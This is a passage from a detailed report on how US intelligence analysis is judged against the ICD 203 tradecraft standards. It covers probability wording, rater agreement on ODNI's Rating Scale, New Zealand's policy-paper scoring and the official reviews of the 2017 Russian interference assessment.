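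Now suppose the true probability of a Torvan attack is 0.22, and the analyst has it exactly right. The correct term is "unlikely". A reader with nothing else to go on takes the midpoint of the 20 to 45 per cent band, which is 0.325. If the true probability is *q* and the reader believes *r*, the reader's expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)²

The first term on the right is unavoidable because the event itself is uncertain. The second is the penalty for believing the wrong probability. Here the first is 0.172 and the second is 0.105², or about 0.011, so the word makes the reader's expected score about 6 per cent worse.

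The penalty is usually smaller than this. If true probabilities are spread evenly across the band, it averages 0.25²/12, or about 0.005. But a small error can change a decision. If moving the 300 US trainers away from the border is worthwhile only when the chance of an attack is above 30 per cent, an official who reads "22 per cent" would leave them in place, while one who reads "unlikely" and takes it to mean 32.5 per cent would move them.

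### How much accuracy the bands cost

Friedman and colleagues measured this loss using 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers gave numerical probabilities on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The researchers rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its band and recalculated the Brier scores. They repeated this with coarser schemes, treating three confidence levels as three equal bands, and phrases like "we assess" as two, because such phrases imply only that something is more likely than not. The table gives the percentage by which rounding worsened the scores. Superforecasters are the top 2 per cent of participants each year.

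| Rounded to | Everyone, mean | Everyone, median | Superforecasters, mean | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD 203's seven bands | 0.7% | 0.9% | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 1.2% | 40.4% | 10.2% |
| Three bands | 11.8% | 7.3% | 236.1% | 54.7% |
| Two bands | 31.4% | 22.1% | 562.0% | 141.7% |

The averages overstate how much superforecasters lose from rounding. Someone who says 99 per cent and is right scores 0.0001. Rounding that forecast to 75 per cent gives 0.0625, which is 625 times as large but still a good score. The medians are a safer guide, and they show that rounding to the ICD 203 bands worsens even the best forecasters' scores by less than 2 per cent. ICD 203 does better than seven equal bands largely because its bands are narrow near 0 and 100, where superforecasters lose the most from rounding.

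The loss is much greater when analysts give only a confidence level or write "we assess" without stating a likelihood. That is a good argument for enforcing the second standard, whether one prefers to express likelihood in words or in numbers.

The study is a limited guide to what happens to real reports. The average forecast was only 76 days from its deadline, and nobody in the tournament stated likelihoods in words. The researchers also made the generous assumption that readers take the midpoint of the right band. Among Wintle and colleagues' readers, best estimates for "unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 points. By the formula above, an error of 20 points adds a penalty of 0.04, nearly four times the penalty in the Torvan example, so misreading the word probably does more damage than rounding the number.

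### The case against numbers

The usual objection to stating likelihood as a number is that it implies false precision. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". The UK government defends using words on similar grounds, saying that most intelligence judgments do not come from quantitative data.

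One answer to Lowenthal is that the two chances differ by ten events in every hundred. It is harder to establish whether analysts can tell such chances apart, but the tournament suggests that many can. Superforecasters could reliably use about 11 categories on average, and an hour's training in probability helped other participants make finer distinctions. But for a little over half of the questions, the researchers found no measurable loss of accuracy for the whole group with seven bands or fewer, so Lowenthal has a point about ordinary forecasters. Barbara Mellers, a psychologist who worked on the study, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that worries about false precision "can be real", but she objected that coarse categories discard the views of the most accurate forecasters.

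An analyst who isn't sure of 22 per cent can write "20 to 25 per cent". ICD 203 already requires analysts to decide roughly where on the scale their judgment falls, so those who use words instead of numbers still have to make the estimate, but the reader doesn't see it.

In survey experiments with national security professionals, *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) found that those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering more information. This contradicts critics' fear that numbers will make officials reckless because a percentage looks like the result of a calculation. But when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers magnified their overconfidence, especially among the weaker estimators. The researchers think training may correct this.

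Stating probabilities as numbers does not reliably protect an analyst's reputation. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that when forecasters had given an event a low probability, using numbers helped their credibility if the event happened and hurt it if it did not. Numbers made no difference for high probabilities. The paper also found that words convey an implicit recommendation more clearly than a probability, and that numbers do the reverse. This is a problem for agencies that prefer words, because their analysts are not supposed to make recommendations.

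Dhami and Mandel (2021) weigh these arguments in *Words or numbers?* and favor numbers. They accept that numbers are harder to elicit from analysts and that readers with weak arithmetic may misunderstand them. But they argue that training and practice can reduce those problems, whereas words are inherently ambiguous. The experiments on readers mostly support their view. The overconfidence result is the best reason for caution, but it is also a reason to train analysts and track the accuracy of their estimates, which is easier with numbers.

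ICD 203 does not prohibit analysts from adding a number to the required term. The Torvan judgment could read: "There is about a 10 per cent chance (very unlikely) that Torva will attack Osmia before 30 September." From 2004 to 2011, a Canadian intelligence unit printed a score out of ten beside each probability term. Wintle and colleagues report that its staff resisted at first, partly because they feared the numbers would look scientifically calculated. The staff got used to the numbers, which drew more attention to the judgments themselves.

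## Scoring a report and getting graders to agree

ODNI's graders score reports against the tradecraft standards using a rubric called the Rating Scale. ODNI has not published it, but outside researchers have used it, and Tim van Gelder has described it. He worked on SWARM, a University of Melbourne project that the US intelligence agencies' research arm funded to improve how groups of analysts reason. The version he describes dates from November 2015 and is 26 pages long. Each standard gets about two pages, with a definition, brief instructions for awarding each level, and further guidance.

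Eight of the nine standards are scored as poor (0), fair (1), good (2) or excellent (3). The accuracy standard has three unnumbered levels, "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned". These labels seem to describe how an analyst states a judgment, so a grader could apply them before the outcome is known. For example, a forecast that Torva will attack if talks fail would presumably count as conditioned.

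### Who does the grading

ODNI's graders belong to its Analytic Integrity and Standards group. Under ICD 203, an ODNI deputy director runs the review programme and chooses regions or subjects each year for particular attention. The group draws a random sample of products from across the agencies. According to Riehle, two graders score each product separately and then discuss their scores until they agree, and a third grader reviews the result. The graders also write comments explaining each score, and ODNI keeps the scores in a database.

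Each agency runs its own reviews as well. At the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the Pentagon, a Product Evaluation Board has worked in much the same way since about 2008. Every six months it picks products at random and gives each one to two analysts from a different division than the author's. These graders have probably not seen the product before and may know little about its subject, so they are less likely to go easy on a colleague but may miss an alternative explanation that a specialist would expect. DIA encourages every analyst to serve as a grader at least once, so the board also teaches analysts the standards.

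### Combining the marks

The Rating Scale has no rule for combining the marks into one score. Van Gelder doesn't know whether ODNI combines them, but would be surprised if nobody there did, since managers like single numbers.

The obvious method is to add up the scores, for a maximum of 24 across the eight numbered standards, but this counts a missing map as heavily as hopeless logic, which few readers would do. Suppose the rewritten Torvan paragraph is excellent on everything except visuals, where it gets 0 because it has no map. Its total is 21. A report that gets 0 for logic and is excellent on everything else would also total 21.

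Giving logic more weight than visuals would help, but someone has to choose the weights, and the right ones may differ between a two-paragraph crisis note and a National Intelligence Estimate. Multiplying the marks would give the illogical report a low score, but it would also give the Torvan paragraph 0 for lacking a map. Another option is to set minimum levels, such as rating a report excellent overall only if its logic is excellent and everything else is at least good. Van Gelder finds this option the most compelling in principle, though someone still has to choose the minimums.

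### What agencies do with the results

DIA reports its scores in aggregate and does not give analysts their individual marks. Managers use the totals to decide what to teach. If many products score badly on alternatives, they can add alternatives to the training course. ODNI also publishes exemplary products within the agencies each year. Jeffrey Bishop (2024), in *Benchmarking Best Practices*, writes that ODNI has also issued two compendiums of good practice and tens of thousands of laminated cards that list the standards, for analysts to wear on a lanyard.

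Scores may also affect individual analysts. A December 2022 law requires the agencies' heads of analysis to tell Congress how they count compliance with ICD 203 in performance reviews, bonuses and promotions. A noisy score matters more when someone's promotion depends on it than when it is averaged with hundreds of others.

Officials say average scores have improved, and Robert Cardillo, then in charge of analysis at DIA, reported in 2010 that its products were steadily getting better against the standards. Averaging cancels out much of the random error by individual graders, but the average also rises if graders as a group become more lenient or analysts learn to write what graders look for, even if the analysis is no better. To check for growing leniency, an agency could mix old products into each new batch without telling the graders their age, and see whether the old ones now score higher.

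Critics quoted by Bishop and Riehle accept that the standards may prevent bad work but doubt that they encourage excellent work. Josh Kerbel, a frequent critic of the standards, thinks modern problems call for creative analysis and that a standard list of rules discourages it.

The standards can also help improve a report before it goes out. Bishop describes an experiment by editors at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps. They labelled each edit with the standard it served, at first to measure how much editing improved the agency's products. They came to think that analysts might accept an edit more readily if it came with a recognised reason, such as "sourcing", than if it looked like the editor's taste.

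### The Pentagon's inspection

ICD 203 sets no minimum number of products agencies must review. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Controls over the Application of Analytic Standards* (2023) shows how much review practice can vary. It covers the intelligence centres of the Army, Navy and Marine Corps, along with Cyber Command.

The three centres kept grading products during the COVID-19 pandemic, but less than before. Cyber Command stopped in March 2020 and had not restarted three years later. It is not formally one of the intelligence agencies, and no Pentagon rule required it to grade its products. The public version of the inspector general's report blacks out the number of products each organisation reviewed.

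During the pandemic, new analysts at the three centres and military analysts at Cyber Command also received no training in the standards. DIA had a ten-day course for its own staff but few places for anyone else. The Marine Corps centre tried out a course in spring 2022 but concluded that it lacked the resources to keep one going. In a survey by a Pentagon council on tradecraft, respondents named gaps in training as their biggest problem.

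The inspector general recommended clearer guidance on who must grade products, a visit by DIA to help Cyber Command restart, and training for the senior analysts and editors who review junior analysts' work. Officials agreed to all three. The training may matter most for consistency, because reviewers who have never studied the standards can only guess how to apply them. The inspectors checked whether reviews took place, but did not test whether two reviewers would give a product the same score.

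DIA's own inspector general reviewed the agency's programmes in the same year. The public notice of the resulting *Evaluation of Analytic Tradecraft Standards* (2023) discloses only that it made one recommendation.

### What the 2025 cuts did to the reviews

In August 2025, ODNI (2025) announced a reorganisation, "ODNI 2.0", that would shrink the office by over 40 per cent within weeks. But Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) gives staff numbers of nearly 2,000 in February, about 1,500 by mid-August and about 1,300 after the reorganisation, a total cut of roughly a third.

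In a fact sheet, ODNI listed the units it planned to close, merge or reduce. The Analytic Integrity and Standards group is not among them, and the fact sheet does not mention product reviews. The group had probably been part of the office for Mission Performance, Analysis and Collection, since it kept its files under that office's initials on the agencies' internal network. That office appears on an organisation chart that ODNI (2025) issued in May, but not in the fact sheet. ICD 203 still requires product reviews, but it is unclear how many people are left to do them.

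Director Tulsi Gabbard listed "upholding tradecraft standards" among the aims of the reorganisation in a letter to staff, according to 6abc's *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%*. The fact sheet also cites the standards as a reason for closing the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote long-range forecasts. It says Gabbard's team reviewed a draft of the group's main report and found that it violated the standards. It gives no scores, and a review by the director's own team is a weaker check than a review by two graders and an independent third grader.

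### Measuring agreement

Suppose two graders mark the same three reports. One gives them 10, 14 and 18 points, and the other gives them 14, 18 and 22. The ordinary correlation between their marks is a perfect 1, because both put the reports in the same order with the same gaps. But the second grader gives each report four more points. With a pass mark of 16, the first would pass one report and the second would pass two.

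The intraclass correlation, or ICC, can take account of this. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports, rather than from differences between the graders or from chance:

*r* = variance between reports / (variance between reports + variance from graders and chance)

In the example, the variance between reports is 16 and the variance from differences in the graders' generosity is 8, so the ICC is 16/24, or 0.67. Researchers commonly call an ICC below 0.40 poor, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good, and anything higher excellent.

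The ICC depends on the reports as well as the graders. If the reports are all about equally good, even small disagreements between graders will produce a low ICC. A high ICC on student work of mixed quality therefore doesn't guarantee a high one on finished products that have already passed several editors.

### Agreement with and without training

Marcoci and colleagues ran two experiments on the Rating Scale with postgraduates from Imperial College London and the London School of Economics. The students were familiar with marking rubrics but had no background in intelligence. They scored reports on invented problems that included all the information needed to solve them. The researchers left out the standard on changes to earlier judgments because there were none.

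In the first experiment, 41 students had about half an hour to study the scale and then scored 27 reports, with three students scoring each report. In the second, 36 different students first practised for 45 minutes in groups of two or three, agreeing on marks for a sample report. They then individually scored 13 of the original reports.

The researchers combined the marks in two ways. One method added them up, to a maximum of 24. The other set minimum levels, which were stricter for evidence and reasoning than for communication. For the top grade, a report had to be excellent on five criteria and at least good on the other three. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. The ICCs are for the average of three raters, and the correlations compare the students' scores with expert ratings of the same reports.

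| | Without practice | With practice |
|---|---|---|
| ICC, marks added up | 0.294 (−0.330 to 0.654) | 0.612 (−0.101 to 0.894) |
| ICC, minimum levels | about 0 (−1.607 to 0.322) | 0.491 (−0.444 to 0.861) |
| Correlation with experts, marks added up | 0.293 | 0.614 |
| Correlation with experts, minimum levels | 0.262 | 0.512 |
| Average gap between two raters, out of 24 | 5.4 points | 4.1 points |

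Practice seems to have helped a lot, but the intervals are so wide that the true effect could be much smaller or nothing at all. Even with practice, they include zero. The ICCs of 0.612 and 0.491 rest on only ten reports, because absences left the other three with two raters each. (An estimated ICC can fall below zero when raters of the same report differ more than raters of different reports.)

The design may also have made the training look more effective than it was. Students who had practised together then scored the same report. If discussion had made one group generous, all its members would have given their report high marks, which would have shown up in the ICC as a real difference between reports. The researchers had also chosen the 13 reports because raters had agreed least on them the first time, and agreement on such reports tends to improve somewhat on a second attempt even without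 training. This second effect may be small, because the average gap on those reports had been 5.6 points, barely above the average for all 27.

In both main comparisons, graders agreed less when they used minimum levels than when they added up the scores for each criterion. This makes sense because, with minimum levels, a disagreement about one criterion can change the whole grade, whereas in a sum it shifts the total by a point or two. Minimum levels best reflect the importance of logic, but they may also be harder to apply consistently.

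The correlations with the experts are encouraging, but the experts were members of the SWARM team, who had written reports for the project and rated one another's. They agreed well, with an ICC of 0.794 for three raters. The results therefore show that trained students came closer to this team's view of good reasoning, which outside logicians or senior analysts might not share.

Practice improved graders' agreement on uncertainty, alternatives, implications and visuals, but not on the description of sources, the accuracy of judgments or the quality of the argument. Those three are among the things readers most need graders to get right. Marcoci and colleagues suggest more specific training or more precise guidelines, and advise against letting anyone grade alone.

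### Fifteen raters and 64 reports

The SWARM researchers then ran a larger experiment in Melbourne. They hired 15 people with experience marking essays, all of whom were doctoral students in the humanities or had a master's or doctorate. After two hours of training, the raters worked separately for four days, and each scored all 64 reports. The reports dealt with four invented problems. Their writers were members of the research team, junior intelligence analysts and people recruited through Facebook, so the quality varied widely.

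A single rater's ICC was 0.366, which is poor. It rose to 0.608 for the average of three raters and 0.897 for the average of all fifteen. Because every rater scored every report, these results are much more precise than the London ones.

Averaging helps because raters' errors partly cancel out. If one rater's scores have a reliability of *r*, the variation between reports makes up a share *r* of the total and error makes up 1 − *r*. Averaging *k* raters whose errors are independent leaves the first part alone and divides the second by *k*. The reliability of the average is then

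*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*) = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. For three raters with *r* = 0.366, it gives 1.098/1.732, or 0.63. The table compares its predictions with what the researchers measured.

| Raters averaged | Predicted | Measured | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.366 | 0.268 to 0.495 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.498 | 0.196 to 0.799 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.608 | 0.416 to 0.800 |
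| 15 | 0.90 | 0.897 | 0.846 to 0.936 |

The formula fits well, though its estimates are slightly too high for two and three raters. This is probably because the measured figures average over every possible pair or trio, and groups that agree badly lower the average more than groups that agree well raise it. The interval for two raters is very wide, so the result depends heavily on which two people an agency picks.

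By the same formula, an agency would need seven raters like these for every report to reach a reliability of 0.8, and sixteen to reach 0.9. Applied in reverse to the London results for three raters, the formula gives a reliability of about 0.12 for a lone rater without practice and 0.34 for one with practice. Marcoci and colleagues call the effect of training on lone raters negligible, which seems too harsh given those figures, but 0.34 is still poor and close to the Melbourne result.

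Dropping one criterion improved agreement almost as much as doubling the number of raters. Without the criterion on visuals, three raters reached 0.759, compared with 0.768 for six raters using the full scale. The raters had disagreed badly about visuals, which had little to do with the reasoning problems they were marking. Accuracy scores had little connection with scores on the other criteria, but that is a weak reason to drop accuracy, because removing a criterion can make a scale more consistent even when it is the one users care about most.

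The published scoring contains an unexplained error. The researchers give the maximum total as 31, but the points they list add up to only 23, with seven criteria worth up to 3 points each and one worth up to 2. If 31 is just a mistake, the results are unaffected, but if some criteria carried extra points, the ICCs apply to a different scoring system from the one described.

### How far this applies to ODNI

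ODNI also uses three people, but two of them discuss their scores until they agree and the third checks those scores, whereas the Melbourne researchers averaged three independent scores. Discussion can catch a mistake, such as when one grader has overlooked an endnote. It can also let the more confident grader prevail, so that the agreed score reflects only one person's opinion. The Melbourne experiment did not test which effect is larger.

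ODNI's graders know intelligence work and have more training than the students, which should help them agree. But real products involve incomplete evidence and problems with no known solution. Their quality also probably varies less than that of the experimental reports, which would lower the ICC. Experience doesn't guarantee agreement, since official reviewers have reached very different verdicts on the 2017 assessment of Russian election interference.

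An agency could settle the matter with little extra work by keeping the scores the two graders gave before their discussion and calculating the ICC. Van Gelder notes that ODNI may have done such research internally, but nobody had published any before SWARM began.

More graders help only if their errors are independent. If they all learned from the same course to reward a long list of sources, averaging their scores would preserve that error. Several copies of one AI grader would also share errors that averaging can't remove.

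### Box-ticking and other complaints

After they had finished, the Melbourne raters discussed the scale in a three-hour focus group. Some thought it rewarded the presence of a feature more than its quality. For example, a report could gain marks on the third standard by putting its assumptions under a separate heading, even if it did this badly. Suppose the Torvan analyst had added a section called "Assumptions" and written only that the satellite images were genuine. A tired grader might give it the marks, even though it leaves out the assumption that matters, which is that Torva would stock ammunition at Kelm before an attack. To notice the omission, the grader has to work out what the argument depends on.

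Raters also complained that analysts could score lower on the scale for attempting more. A report that stated a probability with no explanation could get a "fair", while one that explained it incorrectly could do worse. An analyst who knows this has a reason to leave out the explanation, even though the second standard calls for one. Other raters said that a report could score highly for a clear message without answering the question.

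Some levels were hard to tell apart. One rater often wanted an option between "fair" and "good", because a few sentences on a point were more than a little detail but less than a lot. Criteria also overlapped, so a report that did well on one tended to do well on another. Nobody had told the raters how much each criterion counted towards the total, so some may have adjusted their marks to suit their own idea of what mattered.

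Van Gelder traces several of these problems to ICD 203 itself. The first standard covers sources, data and methods together, so a grader has to give one mark to a report that describes its sources carefully but never mentions its method. Alternatives and logic have separate standards, even though they overlapped in the Torvan paragraph and an analyst cannot logically choose the best explanation without considering others. Splitting the first standard would lengthen the scale, and merging the other two would make it harder to show an analyst what went wrong.

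He also thinks the scale suits neither beginners nor experts. A beginner cannot learn to assess an argument from two pages, and an expert who sees at once that a conclusion doesn't follow still has to work through everything else. To judge the treatment of alternatives properly, a grader must think of the plausible alternatives, which can take as much effort as writing the report.

### Looking for flaws instead

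These problems led SWARM to try a different approach, which van Gelder (2019) calls the Flaws method in *What might an alternative to the ODNI Rating Scale be like*. The grader starts by presuming that a report is sound, then takes marks off for specific faults. For each fault, the grader chooses its type from a list, points to where it occurs and estimates how serious it is. One fatal flaw is enough to rate the whole report as poor.

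In the original Torvan paragraph, the word "therefore" jumps from the arrival of the bridges to a plan for invasion. A grader could record this as an unsupported inference, mark it as fatal and move on to the next report. The analyst would get a list of repairs, which is more useful than a score of 1 for logic. Van Gelder also hopes the method will make graders less likely to reward good writing or a conclusion they happen to know is right.

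The method was at an early stage when van Gelder described it, and he had no results to report. He proposed it only for judging reasoning, not as a full replacement for the Rating Scale. It could well be quicker, but whether it would be more reliable is less clear. Two graders may find different flaws, or find the same one and disagree about whether it is fatal. Omissions are also harder to spot than mistakes, because there is no sentence to point to. The list of flaws would have to include items such as "ignores a plausible alternative", and checking for those takes the same work as it does with the Rating Scale.

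### How New Zealand scores policy advice

New Zealand's government grades its policy papers in a similar way, but much more openly. Independent auditors began assessing officials' advice in the 1990s, first with written comments and later with scores. Every government agency must now assess a random sample of its papers each year, state a target average score in its budget documents, and publish the result in its annual report.

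The Policy Project's *A guide for panels assessing policy advice papers* (2025) explains the method. The Policy Project is a unit in the prime minister's department. Its framework has four standards, divided into seventeen elements:

- Context, which covers why the minister is getting the paper now and what earlier advice said.
- Analysis, which covers the problem, the evidence, the options and the limits of the work, as well as the effects on Māori and on the Treaty of Waitangi.
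- Advice, which should be "free and frank", set out risks and recommend something.
- Action, which covers next steps, implementation and how the government will check the results.

Several elements, such as the demands for unbiased evidence and openness about limitations, resemble those in ICD 203. The largest difference is that New Zealand's officials must recommend a course of action, which US intelligence analysts must not do.

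A panel of three to five people reads the papers. Each member fills in a template, marking every element yes, no or not applicable, and suggests an overall score from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (outstanding), with half points allowed. The panel then meets to agree on one score. Anyone who helped to write a paper should stay out of the discussion of it. The scale describes the levels partly by what a manager should have done with the paper. A paper scored 2 "should not have been signed out", while one scored 3 was good enough to sign despite its shortcomings. Graders may find it easier to imagine this practical decision than to tell "fair" from "good".

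New Zealand's panels must not raise a score because the author was short of time, while ODNI tells its graders to take the deadline into account. In New Zealand, a rushed paper gets the low score it deserves, and the agency can see how much the rush hurt its quality. An ODNI grader has to estimate how good a report could have been in the time available, which gives graders one more thing to disagree about. But ODNI's approach is fairer to an analyst who did well with one night to write.

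Before the scores become final, the panel lists all the papers and their scores where every member can see them. Members ask whether papers with the same score are equally good and whether the highest and lowest differ enough from the rest to justify their scores. Members who have served before also compare the papers with those from the last round, to guard against the growing leniency that could distort ODNI's averages. Riehle's account of ODNI's reviews includes no such step.

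This makes scores more consistent within a panel but not between agencies, because most agencies can choose their own panel. When the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2022) released agencies' scores, it warned that panels applied the scale differently and that treating the results as a league table was "not helpful". The 2025 guide still presents comparison between agencies as a benefit of scoring. It suggests but does not require that an outside reviewer re-mark some of a panel's papers, which would help.

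Small samples add to the uncertainty. The Policy Project suggests sampling at least 50 papers from a large agency but only five to ten from a small one. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error of the average is about 0.08 for 50 papers and about 0.27 for five. A small agency's average score could easily go from 3.3 one year to 3.6 the next without any change in the quality of its work.

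The guide suggests, as an example, that an agency might aim for 70 per cent of papers to score 3 or more and no more than 10 per cent to score 2.5 or less. The first target is redundant because no score lies between 2.5 and 3, so an agency that meets the second target has at least 90 per cent of its papers at 3 or above.

Published ratings are of little use if almost everyone gets the same one. In Britain, the Regulatory Policy Committee checks the evidence behind proposed regulations and rates departments' assessments as fit for purpose or not. Its *How the quality of regulatory assessments compares across departments* (2026) reports that 116 of 122 assessments, or 95 per cent, passed. That may be good news about the final versions, since the committee issues its ratings at the end of its scrutiny, but a pass doesn't help readers decide which of the 116 to rely on.

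## How official reviewers judged the assessment of Russian election interference

In January 2017 the US intelligence agencies published an assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. Official reviewers have since examined it repeatedly and still disagree about whether it met the standards. President Obama ordered the work on 6 December 2016 and wanted it finished before he left office on 20 January. CIA analysts wrote it, with contributions from the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. The agencies produced a closely held version for the president, a top secret version and a public one, all with the same main judgments.

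The main reviews all accept that Vladimir Putin ordered an influence campaign. They disagree about the agencies' judgment that Putin and his government "aspired to help" Donald Trump's chances when possible by discrediting Hillary Clinton. The CIA and FBI had high confidence in this judgment, and the NSA had moderate confidence. Later events cannot easily confirm or refute a motive, so reviewers had little to judge except the reasoning.

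The split in confidence came late. CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) recounts that the first draft put three Russian goals into a single finding: undermining faith in US democracy, damaging Clinton and helping Trump. At the only coordination meeting, on 19 December, everyone accepted high confidence for the first two. The NSA and a few others objected to high confidence for the third because it had few sources and no corroboration, and another judgment was possible. The authors then put the third goal in a separate sentence.

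### Who reviewed it, and what they could see

Republicans on the House Intelligence Committee reported first, in 2018. They found most of the judgments well reasoned but said those on Putin's strategic intentions failed six requirements of ICD 203. The requirements were to describe sources, explain uncertainty, weigh alternatives, base confidence on the quantity and quality of sources, use all relevant information, and remain politically independent. Much of the supporting evidence was too secret to publish, so the public couldn't check the criticisms.

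According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Background on Development of the 2017 HPSCI Majority Staff Report* (2025), the committee's staff spent about 1,400 hours on the assessment and its sources, mostly in a CIA vault, and held 20 interviews. They read every raw report the assessment cited, but they could not search for reports it left out, and the FBI refused to let them question its working-level analysts.

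*Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, the Senate Intelligence Committee's review, appeared in April 2020 under a Republican chairman and with support from both parties. Investigators read the source documents and questioned more than forty intelligence officers. They asked whether the intelligence supported each main line of analysis, whether the tradecraft was sound and whether the committee accepted the conclusion. They found no significant tradecraft problems. Their complaints were about gaps, such as a thin account of Russian interference in 2008 and 2012 and an annex on Russian television that nobody had updated since 2012.

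CIA analysts wrote the 2025 review at Director John Ratcliffe's request, using records the agency had given to congressional investigators. They called the assessment "defensible" overall and praised its 173 classified reports, 74 open-source citations and frank treatment of gaps. But they thought the sentence about helping Trump did not deserve high confidence.

The fourth review is the House Intelligence Committee's *Majority Staff Report on the Intelligence Community Assessment (ICA)* (2025). Devin Nunes, then the committee's chairman, ordered it in 2017, and Republican staff updated it until September 2020. It then stayed with the CIA until Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard declassified it in July 2025. The staff also found most of the assessment's judgments sound, as Columbia Gorge News reported, but concluded that the one on helping Trump broke the standards. Both House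 documents came out of the same staff inquiry, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

| | House majority, 2018 | Senate committee, 2020 | CIA, 2025 | House staff, released 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other main judgments | Mostly sound | Sound | Defensible | Mostly sound |
| Sources on helping Trump | Poorly described | Varied, and they support the judgment | One central report, credible but ambiguous | One unclear fragment |
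| Alternatives | Inadequate | No formal test of competing hypotheses, partly for lack of time | None explored; authors omitted contrary reports | Authors ignored contrary reports or quoted them selectively |
| Confidence | Poorly grounded in the sources | Both levels justified | Moderate fits; high does not | No cited report has Putin directly stating this aim |
| Procedure | Unusually constrained | Rushed, but open and free of pressure | Rushed, with too much involvement by agency heads | Five analysts under unusual direction from above |
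| Steele dossier | – | Main text does not use it | Main text cites it as support | Main text cites it |

### Disagreements about facts

The sentence about helping Trump depended heavily on one clause in a single secret CIA report. In The Federalist's *House Investigators* (2025), the House staff call this evidence a "scant, unclear, and unverifiable fragment of a sentence". A senior CIA operations officer told the agency's reviewers that "five people read it five ways". The reviewers went back to the raw intelligence and found that the authors' reading fitted it best. Both accounts could be right, because the best reading of an ambiguous clause can still be too weak to support high confidence.

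The analysts also relied on the public behaviour of Russian officials and media, and most of them reasoned that hurting Clinton in a two-person race meant helping Trump. The CIA's reviewers found this inference plausible. But Putin might also have expected Clinton to win and wanted her to take office weakened. As evidence for this, the House staff noted that Russia held back what they considered its most damaging material on Clinton, planning to release it after the election. Racket News' *Russiagate Explained* quotes their complaint that the assessment described this material only in general terms, which they thought broke the rule about using all relevant information. Russia may have had other reasons to wait, but the analysts could have set out this evidence and explained why they still favoured their own reading.

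The CIA's reviewers also found omissions. In one case, the assessment cited part of a credible report as evidence for the first two goals but left out information from the same report that conflicted with the third. A small body of other credible reporting suggested that Putin was more ambivalent about who won. The Senate committee did not mention this reporting in its published findings and said only that the evidence as a whole supported the judgments.

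The clearest conflict is over the Steele dossier, a set of unverified reports on Trump and Russia by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. The Clinton campaign and the Democratic Party had paid for the research, though the Senate committee found no evidence that the people who wrote the assessment knew of its political origin. FBI leaders wanted the dossier in the main text, but CIA analysts objected, and the agencies settled on a two-page annex with a disclaimer.

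The Senate Intelligence Committee said the authors did not use the dossier in the body of the assessment or to support any judgment. The statement about the body looks wrong, because the CIA reviewers and the House staff both found a reference to the annex in the main text. The CIA reviewers found it as the fourth bullet supporting the sentence about helping Trump. The dates support the committee's other point, that the judgment did not come from the dossier, since the authors first heard of the dossier on 20 December, the day after their colleagues met to debate the judgment. But a reader who saw the dossier listed as support would not have known that.

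According to further pages released by the Senate Intelligence Committee, the FBI first supplied a summary of Steele's material as the source for one of the assessment's footnotes. After the committee pointed out that the summary did not match the footnote, the FBI withdrew it as a mistake, but did not produce the right document until January 2018.

### Disagreements about what the standards require

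Reviewers who agreed on the facts could still differ over confidence levels. ICD 203 sets no minimum number of sources for any confidence level, but the assessment's own annex said that high confidence generally means high-quality information from multiple sources. The CIA's reviewers applied that definition and concluded that the NSA had chosen the better level. The Senate committee asked instead whether each side had reasonable grounds and had argued openly, so it could approve both levels. The CIA's test is more useful to readers, who want to know how good the evidence is as well as whether the agencies debated it fairly.

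The reviewers disagreed about how far a deadline excuses analysts from considering alternatives. ICD 203 allows for the time available, and the Senate committee accepted the short timetable as one reason the analysts had not formally tested competing hypotheses. The CIA's reviewers replied, in effect, that the election was over and nothing required such haste. The White House's deadline left the analysts less than a week to draft. Still, a paragraph on Putin's possible indifference would not have taken long, especially after the NSA had raised the possibility of another judgment.

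Many of the complaints about procedure have little to do with the nine tradecraft standards and concern events that a grader with only the finished report would not have seen. The National Intelligence Council, the part of ODNI that normally runs joint assessments, received the final draft only hours before publication. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the State Department's intelligence bureau took no part. One business day before the coordination meeting, CIA Director John Brennan told staff that agency heads already had a "strong consensus" on Russia's intent. Drafters told both the Senate committee and the CIA that they had felt no pressure to reach a particular conclusion, but the CIA's reviewers still thought the message could have discouraged dissent.

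The reviewers also graded different things. The Senate committee judged the whole assessment, whereas the CIA concentrated on its most debated sentence. ODNI's Rating Scale scores whole products, so strong sourcing on Russian hacking could have hidden weak sourcing on Putin's motives.

### Replies and investigations

House Democrats rejected the Republican findings in 2018, saying the majority's report was at odds with the agencies' consensus and with "overwhelming evidence" (YubaNet, 2018). The House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Response to DNI Gabbard’s Claims on Russian Election Interference in 2016* (2025) adds that at least four investigations had reaffirmed the assessment, and that Trump's public praise of Putin made it logical for Putin to prefer him. But the Democrats are wrong to cite the CIA review as proof that the dossier played no role. The passage they quote praises the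 assessment's wording and sourcing and does not mention the dossier, which the review criticises at length.

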